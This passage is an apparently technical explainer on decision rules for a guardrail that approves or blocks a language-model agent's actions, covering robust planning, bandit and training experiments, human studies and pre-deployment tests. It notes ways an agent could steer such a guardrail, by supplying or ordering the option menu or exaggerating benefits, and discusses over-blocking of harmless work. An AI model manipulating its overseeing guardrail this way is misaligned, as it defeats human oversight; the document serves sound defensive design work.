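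The 2024 bound of Bengio and colleagues fits this scheme, although they apply it to one action at a time. The bound's chance of failure, delta, already covers every step, so the designer counts it only once per run. The chance of harm over the run is at most the budget plus delta. If that total is limited to 1%, split equally between the budget and delta, M3's prior weight of 0.1 requires a kappa below 0.0005.

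An agent limited by a running total can use up its budget on trivial steps and then run out halfway through moving a database, so the designer should reserve part of the budget for getting back to a safe state. If the budget resets for each run, risk still accumulates across runs. A hundred independent runs, each with a 1% chance of causing harm, have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

A limit on the whole run can also make a guardrail overturn its plan, even if it averages its models. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of harm, a test has an even chance of revealing an urgent fault, and the repair has a 2% chance of causing harm. A plan to run the test and repair the fault if it appears has a 1% risk, which is within the limit. But once the fault appears, the rest of the plan has a 2% risk, and a guardrail that applies the 1% limit to what remains will block the repair. *Risk averse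 stochastic programming* (Pichler, Liu and Shapiro, 2019) cites a 1996 example by Haviv in which a constraint has a similar effect. The running total blocks this repair too, because it keeps every possible path within the limit, which is stricter than keeping the average within it.

### One unknown model, or a new one at each step

When the models disagree, the estimated risk of the run also depends on whether the guardrail averages their harm probabilities before or after compounding them across the run's actions. Suppose the guardrail allows 25 changes to the server in the running example.

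| | M1 (weight 0.6) | M2 (weight 0.3) | M3 (weight 0.1) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability, one change | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0236 |
| Probability of any harm in 25 changes | 0.025 | 0.222 | 0.996 | 0.181 |

Compounding over the 25 steps within each model and then averaging gives about 18%, which is correct if one of the three models is true throughout and nobody knows which. Averaging first, to get 0.0236 per step, and then compounding gives about 45%. That is correct if the true model is picked at random at each step, as it would be if every change were on a different server, drawn at random from a fleet in which 60%, 30% and 10% of the servers match M1, M2 and M3.

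The expected number of harmful changes is 0.59 in both cases. With one true model, the harm is concentrated in the worlds where M3 is right, so more runs are harmless, but those with any harm average about three harmful changes. If every harmful change does the same damage, the order of the calculation doesn't affect the expected loss. The order matters when only the first harm counts, such as the loss of all the backups.

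A guardrail that updates its weights after each change gets the same 18% by compounding its falling estimates of harm. After 24 harmless changes, M3 has almost no weight left and the averaged harm probability of the next change is down to 0.0037. Using the first step's estimate for all 25 steps is a mistake because it ignores what the guardrail would learn during the run.

Maxmin gives 99.6% on either reading, because M3 is the worst model at every step. The readings differ under maxmin only when different models are worst at different steps. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language in which every unknown probability has a name, and choices with the same name share one unknown value. In one of its example programs, a fair coin picks one of two branches. Each branch returns R with an unknown probability,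 and otherwise one branch returns G and the other returns B. If both branches use the same name, G and B are always equally likely, so a bet that gains 1 on G and loses 1 on B is worth exactly 0. If they use different names, the bet can be worth anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The language rejects a program that uses one name twice on the same path, because the programmer could have meant either to reuse the earlier result or to draw again. A guardrail designer has to settle much the same question for every uncertain fact about the server.

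### The worst-case Bellman equation

Research on planning treats runs like these as Markov decision processes. Such a process has a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a reward for each move. A discount factor gamma, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Bellman equation defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow it:

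value of s = the maximum over actions a of E[reward + gamma × value of the next state]

The best plan can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are often poor. This was the motivation for Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and for Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, which also appeared as an article in 2005. Both replace the single set of probabilities with a credible set and take the worst case at each step:

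value of s = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over credible probabilities p of E_p[reward + gamma × value of the next state]

To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of gamma, so when gamma is 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that for a convenient type of set, the worst-case computing time is no greater than for the ordinary equation. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the result is a lower bound on the plan's true value if the credible set contains the true probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses past observations to build a set that has a chosen chance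 of containing the true probabilities.

Discounting is a poor fit for a safety limit. With gamma at 0.9, harm at the 25th step counts only 8% as much as harm at the first. A guardrail for runs of limited length can set gamma to 1.

The equation takes its minimum separately for each state and action. These worst cases form a single credible model only if the set is rectangular, the same property that kept maxmin from overturning its plans. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that with a rectangular set and a fixed plan, finding the worst model is itself an ordinary planning problem. An imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities state by state, just as a planner picks actions.

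### Why the plans are too cautious

Suppose an agent has to update services A and B, in that order, and exactly one of them depends on the old Python version. In model J it is A, and in model K it is B. Updating the dependent service has a 20% chance of causing harm, which subtracts 1,000 from the run's value and counts only once. Finishing both updates adds 300. Under either model, the run has a 20% chance of harm and an expected value of 300 − 200 = 100.

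The worst-case equation works backwards from B to A. At B the worst model is K, so finishing is worth 100 if no harm has occurred yet. At A the worst model is J, which gives the agent a 20% chance of causing harm and finishing with −700, and an 80% chance of reaching B unharmed. The run is therefore worth 0.2 × (−700) + 0.8 × 100 = −60, so the guardrail blocks it. This calculation uses J at A and K at B, although J and K can't both be true.

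The error grows with the length of the run. If exactly one of 25 services is dependent, the true risk is still 20%, but the rectangular calculation gives 99.6% because it treats every service as the dependent one.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the problem geometrically in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the estimation errors have a limited total size, the credible models form a ball around the best estimate, and the smallest rectangular set that contains it is like a box. In two dimensions the ball fills 79% of the box, but in ten it fills only 0.25%. Most of the remaining volume is near the corners, where many estimates are badly wrong at once. Volume isn't probability, but a worst-case rule bases its decisions on the worst models in the box, and those are in the corners.

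Another drawback is that a rectangular plan may gain nothing from experience. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, but nobody knows which is which. With gamma at 0.9, flipping a coin every time is worth 2.37. Flipping it once and then always taking the action that the first result shows to be good is worth 4.29 under either model. But the standard theory for rectangular sets requires the set to include everything between the two models. In the model halfway between them, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn and no plan is worth more than 2.37. The same limit applies if the good action can change between visits. A designer who knows that the facts are fixed can do much better if the plan may depend on what has already happened.

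### What can be computed without rectangular sets

For general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. In one proof, Grand-Clément uses a process that moves between points on a map and earns a reward only at its starting point. In every credible model, the probabilities of moving into each point add up to 1, as do those of moving out. The worst model keeps the process away from the start for as long as possible, and the longest guaranteed absence is a tour that visits every other point once before returning. Finding the worst model would therefore show whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that approximating the worst case is also NP-hard, and describes weaker forms of rectangularity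 that keep the computation manageable.

A guardrail with a short list of models avoids this difficulty when it only has to check a plan. It can calculate the risk of the whole run under each of M1, M2 and M3 and take the highest, which gives the correct 20% for the two services. For this to work, the agent must submit a plan that includes what it will do after each possible result. Many agents decide on one step at a time, so the guardrail also has to predict their later choices.

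Kumar and colleagues show that the hardness proof does not apply to one useful family of larger sets. The proof needs sets with many separate linear constraints, but their ball has only a limit on the total error. A single rectangular set covering the whole ball would allow the full error in every state and action at once. They instead treat the ball as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, each of which divides the total error differently among the states and actions, so finding the worst case means finding the worst division. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this idea found worst cases much more effectively than brute-force search.

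Even with a rectangular set, several plans can tie in the worst case. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) breaks such ties in favour of plans that do better under less adverse models. This leaves the worst-case result unchanged and recovers some of the benefit that planning only for the worst case would miss.

### Minimising regret over a run

Regret can also be measured over a whole run, as the gap between a plan's value and the value of the best plan for the true model. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, minimise the largest such gap over a finite list of models, which doesn't have to be rectangular. They prove that finding the plan with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard even for a finite list. Their program, KAPS, searches all possible plans but skips any group that it can prove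 contains nothing better than the best plan found so far.

The tests compared KAPS with five other methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. KAPS had the lowest regret, or tied for it, on 11 problems and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved that its plan was the best possible on nine problems, while an older exact method based on integer programming did so on three. The table gives the largest regret on seven of the problems.

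| Problem | Plan for the averaged model | Regret added up over short stretches | Integer programming | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5.92 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Cliff walking | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Maintenance, small | 580 | 561 | 555 | 555 |
| Disaster rescue, small | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Disaster rescue, large | 3.33 | 3.56 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Frozen lake, 6 by 6 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
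| Taxi | 35.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

The method that adds up regret over short stretches did badly on several problems, which is another case where step-by-step scores were a poor guide to a whole run. The plan from the averaged model did better than might be expected for one computed in less than a second, and it tied with KAPS on two of the 13 problems. The comparison isn't a fair test of Bayesian averaging, though. It averages the transition probabilities before planning, which amounts to drawing a new model at each step, and it measures worst-case regret, which averaging isn't designed to minimise.

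Each of these plans bases its actions on the current state alone, so it can't use what happens during the run to infer which model is right. Lutz and colleagues impose this restriction because they are mainly interested in cases where the true model becomes known just before the run starts, and people have time to prepare only a few plans. Using two plans instead of one eliminated regret in the power-management and frozen-lake problems and reduced it substantially in the others. With two plans, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds on maintenance problems with up to 501 states or up to 100 models. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the idea to continuous, non-rectangular sets, scoring a group of plans under each model by the plan that performs best under that model.

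A guardrail could use this approach whenever a quick, harmless diagnostic can identify the right model. People would approve two plans for the server in advance, one in case it has hidden dependencies and one in case it doesn't, and the guardrail would pick between them after the diagnostic.

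## How the rules have behaved over repeated choices

Only a few experiments have tested these rules over many choices. Most use simulated games, such as the exploding bandit, that are simple enough for researchers to calculate the best policy and measure how far each rule falls short of it.

### A bandit with a trap

The most direct comparison of maxmin with averaging comes from the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other yields 1 with probability 0.3. At first, the agent doesn't know which arm is which, or whether the world is safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm contains a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 pulls and a trap that goes off on 1% of pulls. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm therefore averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, and the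 other arm averages 0.3.

The maxmin agent averages over which arm pays more but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents average over both, starting from a prior probability that the world is risky. The greedy Bayesian agents always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. The others use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. The table gives each agent's expected regret over the whole run.

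| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maxmin | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 125 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595 | 950 |
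| 1% | Maxmin | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the maxmin agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and it needed no prior on the risk. The Bayesian agents with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm, usually until the trap went off. When most worlds were safe, the maxmin agent typically pulled the poorer arm 99 times out of 100 and missed more than half of the available reward. It also avoided the only arm that could have shown that the world was safe.

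The result depends on how wrong the prior is. Once an averaging agent knows which arm has the higher usual reward, it prefers that arm only if it puts the probability of a risky world below 4%. At 4%, the arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.3, the same as the other arm's. A designer who put the probability at 10% when it was really 99% would still have got the cautious choice. Maxmin therefore protects against underestimating the risk so much that the estimate falls below 4%, but it gives up 0.4 per pull in every safe world. If only 1% of worlds are risky, the higher-reward arm averages 0.6 per pull, traps included, so maxmin does worse on average. Aryal and colleagues didn't test the opposite mistake, a prior of 99% in mostly safe worlds, which would presumably make an averaging agent lose about as much reward as maxmin does.

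In another test by Aryal and colleagues, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An opponent may choose new values before every pull, so the agent can't learn anything useful. The maxmin agent always pulls arm 2, which limits its regret to 0.3 per pull, compared with up to 0.5 for always pulling arm 1. But the Bayesian agents in this test started certain of one extreme combination of the two probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have favoured arm 2, so the test illustrates how averaging depends on the prior but doesn't show that a sensible prior does badly.

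Both games have only two arms and no states, so one pull never changes what the next can do, whereas the steps an agent has already taken in moving a database affect what it can do next.

### A hazard that few cars have crossed

Löhr and colleagues tested their credible sets in a task where actions have lasting effects. A car must cross a small grid to reach a goal. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. The direct route has an expected reward of 20.4, while a 26-step detour that avoids the hazards earns 14. The car plans its whole route from a fixed record that contains 1,000 crossings of every ordinary cell but only 1 to 50 of each hazard cell.

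The study compared three planners. The first estimates each crash probability as the share of recorded crossings that ended in a crash, then maximises expected reward. The second uses the same estimates but minimises the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes. The third also minimises that average, but uses the highest crash probabilities consistent with the record. That upper limit is 0.85 after one crossing without a crash and 0.09 after twenty.

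The third planner always took the detour and never crashed. The first averaged a reward of 19.1 and crashed in 27% of drives. The second took the direct route when the record was short, because it estimated the risk of a hazard cell as zero until a crash occurred there. On a map with 8,126 open cells, where the direct route had a 13.5% chance of a crash, the second planner took that route with up to 67 recorded crossings per hazard cell and reliably avoided it only with 167 or more.

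This is good evidence against treating an unobserved harm as impossible, but weaker evidence for maxmin. The experiment didn't include a Bayesian planner with a uniform prior, which would put the crash probability at 0.1 after eight harmless crossings. It also didn't include a planner that applied plain maxmin to expected reward. With enough data, that planner would take the direct route, since an expected reward of 20.4 is more than 14. The third planner is cautious about a well-measured hazard because it focuses on bad outcomes, and about a poorly measured one because of the credible set.

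The detour also looked safe only because the ordinary cells had a long record of harmless crossings. The worst case assigns every cell its highest credible crash probability at once, as a rectangular set does. With 1,000 harmless crossings per cell, this gives the detour a 4.6% chance of a crash, but with 100 it would give 38%, although the true chance is zero. A guardrail with little data about anything would therefore rate every long plan as dangerous.

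The researchers also simulated a hospital that sends patients home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. These are single decisions, but the simulation shows what can happen when a worst-case rule uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. The penalty is 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and 4 or 8 for needless intensive care. One unusual form of sepsis appeared only about six times in the training data.

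Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under a single network gave an average cost of 1.63, and 10.2 in the costliest cases. The method of Löhr and colleagues averaged 1.97 overall and 6.7 in the costliest cases. Applying their worst-case rule to the range of probabilities from an ensemble of ten networks also reduced the costliest mistakes, but the average cost was roughly three times as high because the rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care. The same thing happened when they combined a focus on bad outcomes with one network's estimates, so the ensemble was not the only cause. With 30 examples of the unusual sepsis instead of six, the ensemble did about as well as their method in the costliest cases (6.36 against 6.49).

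### Sailing with more or less optimism

The best test of alpha-maxmin over a sequence of choices is in *Feeling Optimistic* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023), which uses a simulated boat. The boat's planner tries out possible moves in a simulator before choosing one. Its budget of 500 samples is too small to determine the probabilities, so it keeps a set of possible probabilities and applies alpha-maxmin at every step it looks ahead.

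A boat with a broken rudder has to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid with damaging reefs around the edge. The wind in every cell has a 10% chance of shifting, so the planner almost never meets the same situation twice. Over 500 random pairs of starting points and goals, the fully cautious setting kept the boat almost entirely off the reefs but earned much less reward. The boat spent more time on the reefs as the weight on the best case increased. A moderate setting earned up to about 10% more than UCT, a standard planner that ignores ambiguity, while full optimism took too many risks and did worse.

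GBOP, an existing worst-case planner, often got stuck on the reefs. Beard and colleagues suspect that its confidence intervals are uninformative when the outcomes vary so much. If they are right, a worst-case rule needs an informative credible set to be safe as well as useful, because if the worst case looks equally bad for every move, the rule gives no reason to avoid the reefs.

The 10% gain is for the best setting in one environment, and UCT looked ahead 25 steps while the new planner looked ahead 50. The researchers also did not report how often the planner abandoned an earlier plan, which alpha-maxmin can do even with a rectangular set. In the paper's text, alpha is the weight on the best case, but in the pseudocode it is the weight on the worst case. A guardrail with the same mistake would be least cautious at the setting meant to be most cautious.

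### Training against the largest regret

Minimax regret has been tested in a different way, by using it to select the situations an agent trains on. The aim is to prevent goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal competently because it coincided with the right one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may just learn to go to that corner.

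Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, and in practice it stops a little short of the maximum, say within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the cheese is in the corner in at least 99% of the mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training can therefore produce such a mouse, even though it may fail in almost every maze when the cheese is placed elsewhere.

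Under minimax regret, an adversary picks the mazes where the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is largest. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a policy that always takes the best route has zero regret in every maze. Any policy within 0.01 of that optimum has regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and therefore in any mix of mazes it meets later.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games, varying the share of training mazes that could reveal the wrong goal. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the games and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods store mazes with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly, and the more advanced one also edits them to create similar mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with a share of 1%, and some did so with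 less. When it was given the true best result for each maze, the more advanced method worked in all three games at every share above zero that they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

The true best result is usually unavailable, so the methods can substitute the best result the mouse has achieved in that maze. This substitute failed in the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes had few keys and many chests, so collecting every key was sensible. In the rare mazes with many keys and few chests, the mouse seldom did well by chance. Its best recorded result there was low, which made its estimated regret low too, so the adversary neglected the mazes that mattered most. Ordinary training did better than the advanced method in this game. A guardrail that uses minimax regret could similarly underestimate the regret of a poor decision if nobody has found the best available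 action.

Maxmin can also fail as a training objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the lowest expected reward can produce the wrong goal when some mazes offer little reward under any policy. If a maze has no route to the cheese, every policy earns nothing there. An adversary that selects for low reward can keep choosing such mazes, and the mouse learns nothing from them. The maxmin guardrail depended on unavoidable losses in the same way when it allowed the server change after a model with an unrelated disk failure was added to the set.

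The method needs correct rewards in the rare mazes and some way to reach those mazes. When the training mix contained no rare mazes, the advanced method succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Training a harm predictor this way would require correct labels for unusual actions, which are the hardest to label. Training with the method also took nearly twice as long.

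### What people do when news arrives

Experiments on people address the conflict between dynamic consistency and consequentialism. *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) gave 90 people nearly the same problem as the one with two servers and two safeguards. An urn held 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in an unknown proportion. Yellow corresponds to cause R, blue to B and green to G.

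Participants chose between betting on "yellow or green" and "blue or green", and then between betting on yellow and blue, for a prize of 4 euros. They also stated what they would choose in each case after learning that the ball wasn't green. As with the servers, a consequentialist makes the same choice in both cases after learning this, while a dynamically consistent person sticks to the original bets.

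The researchers excluded six people who were indifferent in at least one choice. Of the other 84, 65 were consequentialist and 27 were dynamically consistent. These counts exaggerate the difference, because someone choosing at random would pass the test for consequentialism half the time and the test for dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. But among the 52 people who weren't neutral towards ambiguity, 79% were consequentialist and only 12% were dynamically consistent, which is less than chance would produce. The published version, *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), also reports that the difference is larger among ambiguity-averse people.

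Of the 35 people who were both ambiguity-averse and consequentialist, 29 bet on yellow after the news, as a maxmin decision-maker does after updating every model by Bayes' rule. The other six bet on blue, which fits maximum-likelihood updating.

Participants in that study only imagined the news. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 people real information. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Participants picked one winning colour for an odd draw and one for an even draw. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even was a perfect hedge that guaranteed exactly 67 winning cards, one more than choosing red for both. Participants then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even, which removed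 the hedge, and chose again.

| | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 84 | 157 |
| Dynamically consistent | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Consequentialist | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| Ambiguity-averse people | 46 | 51 |
| Dynamically consistent among them | 13% | 53% |
| Consequentialist among them | 76% | 74% |

Much of the difference in dynamic consistency comes from 43 people in the second study who chose red for both, although the hedge was slightly better. Most of them could then stay with red and count as consistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues regard this as a shortcut for avoiding ambiguity. If such choices don't count as consistent, the share of consistent people falls from 66.2% to 38.9%, and to 17.6% among ambiguity-averse people. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who hedged, 17 switched to red after the news and 4 kept their plan.

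These results come from choices with very low stakes, since the dominated choice cost about 5 cents on average. Participants in the second study also didn't know they would choose again. They couldn't plan around their later choices, so the study can't show whether people would use consistent planning.

Even if a large majority of people chose the same way at high stakes, that wouldn't settle what a guardrail should do. Dominiak and colleagues take their result as evidence that consequentialism is the more plausible principle of rationality, but people could commonly reverse their plans and still be wrong to do so. Bleichrodt and colleagues limit their recommendation to describing behaviour. A guardrail can also keep the records that dynamic consistency requires, though few people keep them. The experiments are more useful as a warning about calibration, because engineers who judge some cases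 before a test result and others after it may give verdicts that don't fit any dynamically consistent rule.

### Smooth ambiguity and the length of a run

None of these experiments tested smooth ambiguity, and none involved a guardrail checking the actions of a language-model agent. The trap bandit shows why smooth ambiguity in particular needs a test over a sequence. Suppose the agent knows which arm yields more reward and gives a risky world a weight of 1%. If the guardrail scores one pull at a time with an exponential phi, it ranks that arm higher as long as lambda is below about 0.24. If it scores a plan to pull the same arm 100 times, every value is 100 times larger, so the limit drops to about 0.0024.

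With lambda at 0.01, the guardrail would therefore approve each of the 100 pulls separately but reject them as a single plan. Alpha-maxmin doesn't have this problem here, because it switches arms at an alpha of 0.04 in both cases. Marinacci and colleagues explain how an experiment based on their condition for dynamic consistency could check for such conflicts. Until someone runs one on a smooth-ambiguity guardrail, a designer has to choose between applying lambda to one action and applying it to a whole run, with no evidence about which works better.

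## Choosing a rule for a given guardrail and testing it

No rule did best in every experiment, so a designer should first check how much the choice matters. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) studies whether one decision can do well under several criteria, with an application to pricing. In the server example, review is the best action under averaging, minimax regret, smooth ambiguity with lambda at 0.5 and alpha-maxmin with alpha at 0.5, and it scores only 4 less than blocking under maxmin. If one action does this well across rules in most of a guardrail's cases, the designer can work on improving the world models instead of choosing among rules.

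Otherwise, six questions narrow the choice. Answering them in order helps, because an early answer can make later ones easier or unnecessary.

### Six questions, in order

The choice of rule depends on whether the default action, blocking, is safe under every credible model. Checking this means working out what blocking would lead to under each model and at each stage of a job, including halfway through a database move. If blocking is always harmless, a maxmin veto is easy to explain, and its mistakes only leave tasks unfinished. If blocking can cause harm, it needs its own value under each model, and a threshold on the proposed action alone is unsuitable. Building a safe default, such as an automatic restore, is often better than looking for a rule that can handle a dangerous one.

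A designer also needs to know whether the posterior weights are reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that misspecified models, too little data or a bad prior can make a posterior wrong. A designer can check the prior by recomputing the verdicts with several others. If the verdicts hardly change, averaging is good enough. A good track record is another reason to trust the weights. Heal and Millner give the example of the website FiveThirtyEight, which weighted election polls by their past accuracy and produced a forecast more accurate than any single poll. A similar record could justify trusting the weights for routine file edits. But Heal and Millner warn that past accuracy may be a poor guide when conditions change, and a guardrail's hardest cases are often unfamiliar.

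Sometimes a designer can rank models by likelihood but can't give them reliable probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest stating only which scenarios are less likely than others and taking the worst case over all weights consistent with that order. Suppose the designer will say only that M1 is at least as likely as M2, and M2 at least as likely as M3. The worst weights for allowing the change and for review are then one third on each model. Review scores 2.5, allowing scores −60 and blocking scores 0, so the guardrail chooses review. This method uses vague knowledge well and requires no alpha or lambda. It still needs a cutoff for stray models, because an order alone allows every model on the list to have equal weight. If even the order is in doubt, the designer can apply maxmin or minimax regret to a short list of models that somebody is prepared to defend.

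Whether the harm can be undone may matter more than the choice of rule. If a rollback cut the loss from 1,000 to 20, allowing the server change would be the best action under all three models, and every rule would allow it. Someone needs to have tested the rollback, because the models may differ on whether an untested one would work. For irreversible harm, the guardrail should apply a harm limit before ranking the actions by any rule.

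Review only helps if reviewers are available when the guardrail needs them and catch the harm. The example assumes that they prevent 95% of it. With the other figures unchanged, review ranks above blocking under averaging if they prevent at least about 75%, but the threshold is 92.5% under minimax regret and 97% under maxmin. A designer can measure the real figure by putting simulated bad requests in the queue, including at busy times. Without review, averaging and all four alternatives block the server change, except alpha-maxmin with alpha below about 0.045.

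The choice of rule depends partly on how many steps a run has. If each run is a single decision, the guardrail has no earlier plan to overturn. Averaging suits longer runs better, because it lets the guardrail keep to its plans without an added mechanism. With another rule, the simplest remedy is to keep an approved plan unless a change is better under every credible model. Long runs also need a risk budget, whichever rule the guardrail uses to rank actions.

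Finally, if the agent supplies the menu, minimax regret is unsafe without a fixed reference menu, and alpha-maxmin favors options whose benefits the agent exaggerates. Anderson and Zachary also show that minimax regret can produce a cycle when it compares options two at a time, ranking y above x, z above y and x above z. A guardrail that uses minimax regret should therefore compare the whole menu at once, or the agent could influence the result through the order of its proposals.

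### How much harm each rule tolerates before blocking

When M3's harm probability is 0.02, averaging and all four alternatives lead to review. A designer can measure a rule's caution by raising that probability and noting where the guardrail switches from reviewing the change to blocking it.

The second column of results covers a case where the change is part of an emergency response. Blocking the change delays it, which causes a loss of 30 under M1 and M2. Under M3, the critical services that still run on the old version can handle the emergency, so blocking causes no loss.

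| Rule | Switches to blocking when blocking is safe | Switches to blocking when blocking costs 30 under M1 and M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Smooth ambiguity, lambda = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Averaging | never | never |

This order is specific to the example and its settings. When blocking is safe, smooth ambiguity with lambda at 0.2 switches at 0.32, which is later than minimax regret. Alpha-maxmin with alpha below about 0.4 also switches later than minimax regret. Averaging never switches because M3's weight is only 0.1. If that weight were above about 0.12, averaging would also block the change when M3 predicted that harm was certain.

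When blocking has a large downside and M3's harm probability is back at 0.2, the rules agree on review. Maxmin chooses it because its worst value is −4, compared with −30 for blocking. Minimax regret chooses it because its largest regret is 4, compared with 39 for blocking. Alpha-maxmin chooses review if alpha is above about 0.016, and smooth ambiguity does so at any lambda. Maxmin therefore doesn't always choose blocking, and in this example the rules disagree mainly when blocking is safe.

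That agreement depends on having a reviewer. Without one, averaging allows the change, because allowing is worth −13.6 on average and blocking is worth −27. The other four rules block it at the table's settings. A designer who relies on the agreement should make sure somebody answers review requests at night.

### Tests before deployment

The server example can be used as a first check on the code. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maxmin with minimax regret. With the original figures, maxmin should block the change and minimax regret should send it for review. The remaining tests are for finding weaknesses in the rule and its settings.

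| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Add a model, with a weight of one in a billion, that predicts certain harm from a routine task | The guardrail stops allowing the task |
| Enter a model twice, or split it into several versions | The verdict changes although nobody has learned anything |
| Multiply every value by ten | The verdict changes |
| Add an option that nobody would choose | The choice among the other options changes |
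| Replay recorded runs one step at a time | The guardrail drops an approved plan for one that is worse under some credible model |
| Run the guardrail silently on actions known to be harmless | It would block too many of them for the harm it prevents |

Maxmin and plain minimax regret fail the test with the far-fetched model if they have no cutoff, and smooth ambiguity with lambda at 0.5 fails it too. After adding a cutoff or penalty that fixes this, the designer should raise the far-fetched model's weight until the rule's decision changes. The weight at which it changes is the lowest probability at which the model can decide the outcome, and the people responsible for the guardrail should know it.

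Duplicates are likely when one language model writes all the world models. If a copy of M3 enters with the same weight as the original, M3's total share rises from 10% to about 18% after the weights are rescaled. Averaging still chooses review, but smooth ambiguity with lambda at 0.5 switches to blocking. Splitting M3's weight between copies can have the opposite effect under maxmin, because the copies may drop out of the credible set.

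If the verdict changes in the rescaling test, some setting, usually lambda or a penalty attached to a model, depends on the units. The designer can fix this by defining that setting relative to a standard amount, such as the value of an ordinary task.

Minimax regret fails the test with the unwanted option unless it uses a fixed reference menu. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) notes that alpha-maxmin behaves like maxmin when someone adds options to the menu. If adding an option changes how maxmin or alpha-maxmin chooses among the existing ones, the likely cause is a bug.

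A change of plan during a replay may be justified, since new evidence can make the new plan better under every credible model. The tester should look for changes without that justification, and for runs that ended worse under every model than another plan available at the start. With smooth ambiguity, the tester should also score each run as a whole and step by step, since the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

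The harmless actions a guardrail blocks are hard to count, because a blocked action never runs and nobody learns what it would have done. The guardrail can instead run for a while on a test system where harm doesn't matter, recording its verdicts without enforcing them. In the server example, needlessly blocking 100 tasks is about as bad as one serious harm, so a guardrail that blocks more than 100 harmless actions for each serious harm it prevents does more damage than good. The test set must include harmful actions too, or a guardrail that allows everything would pass.

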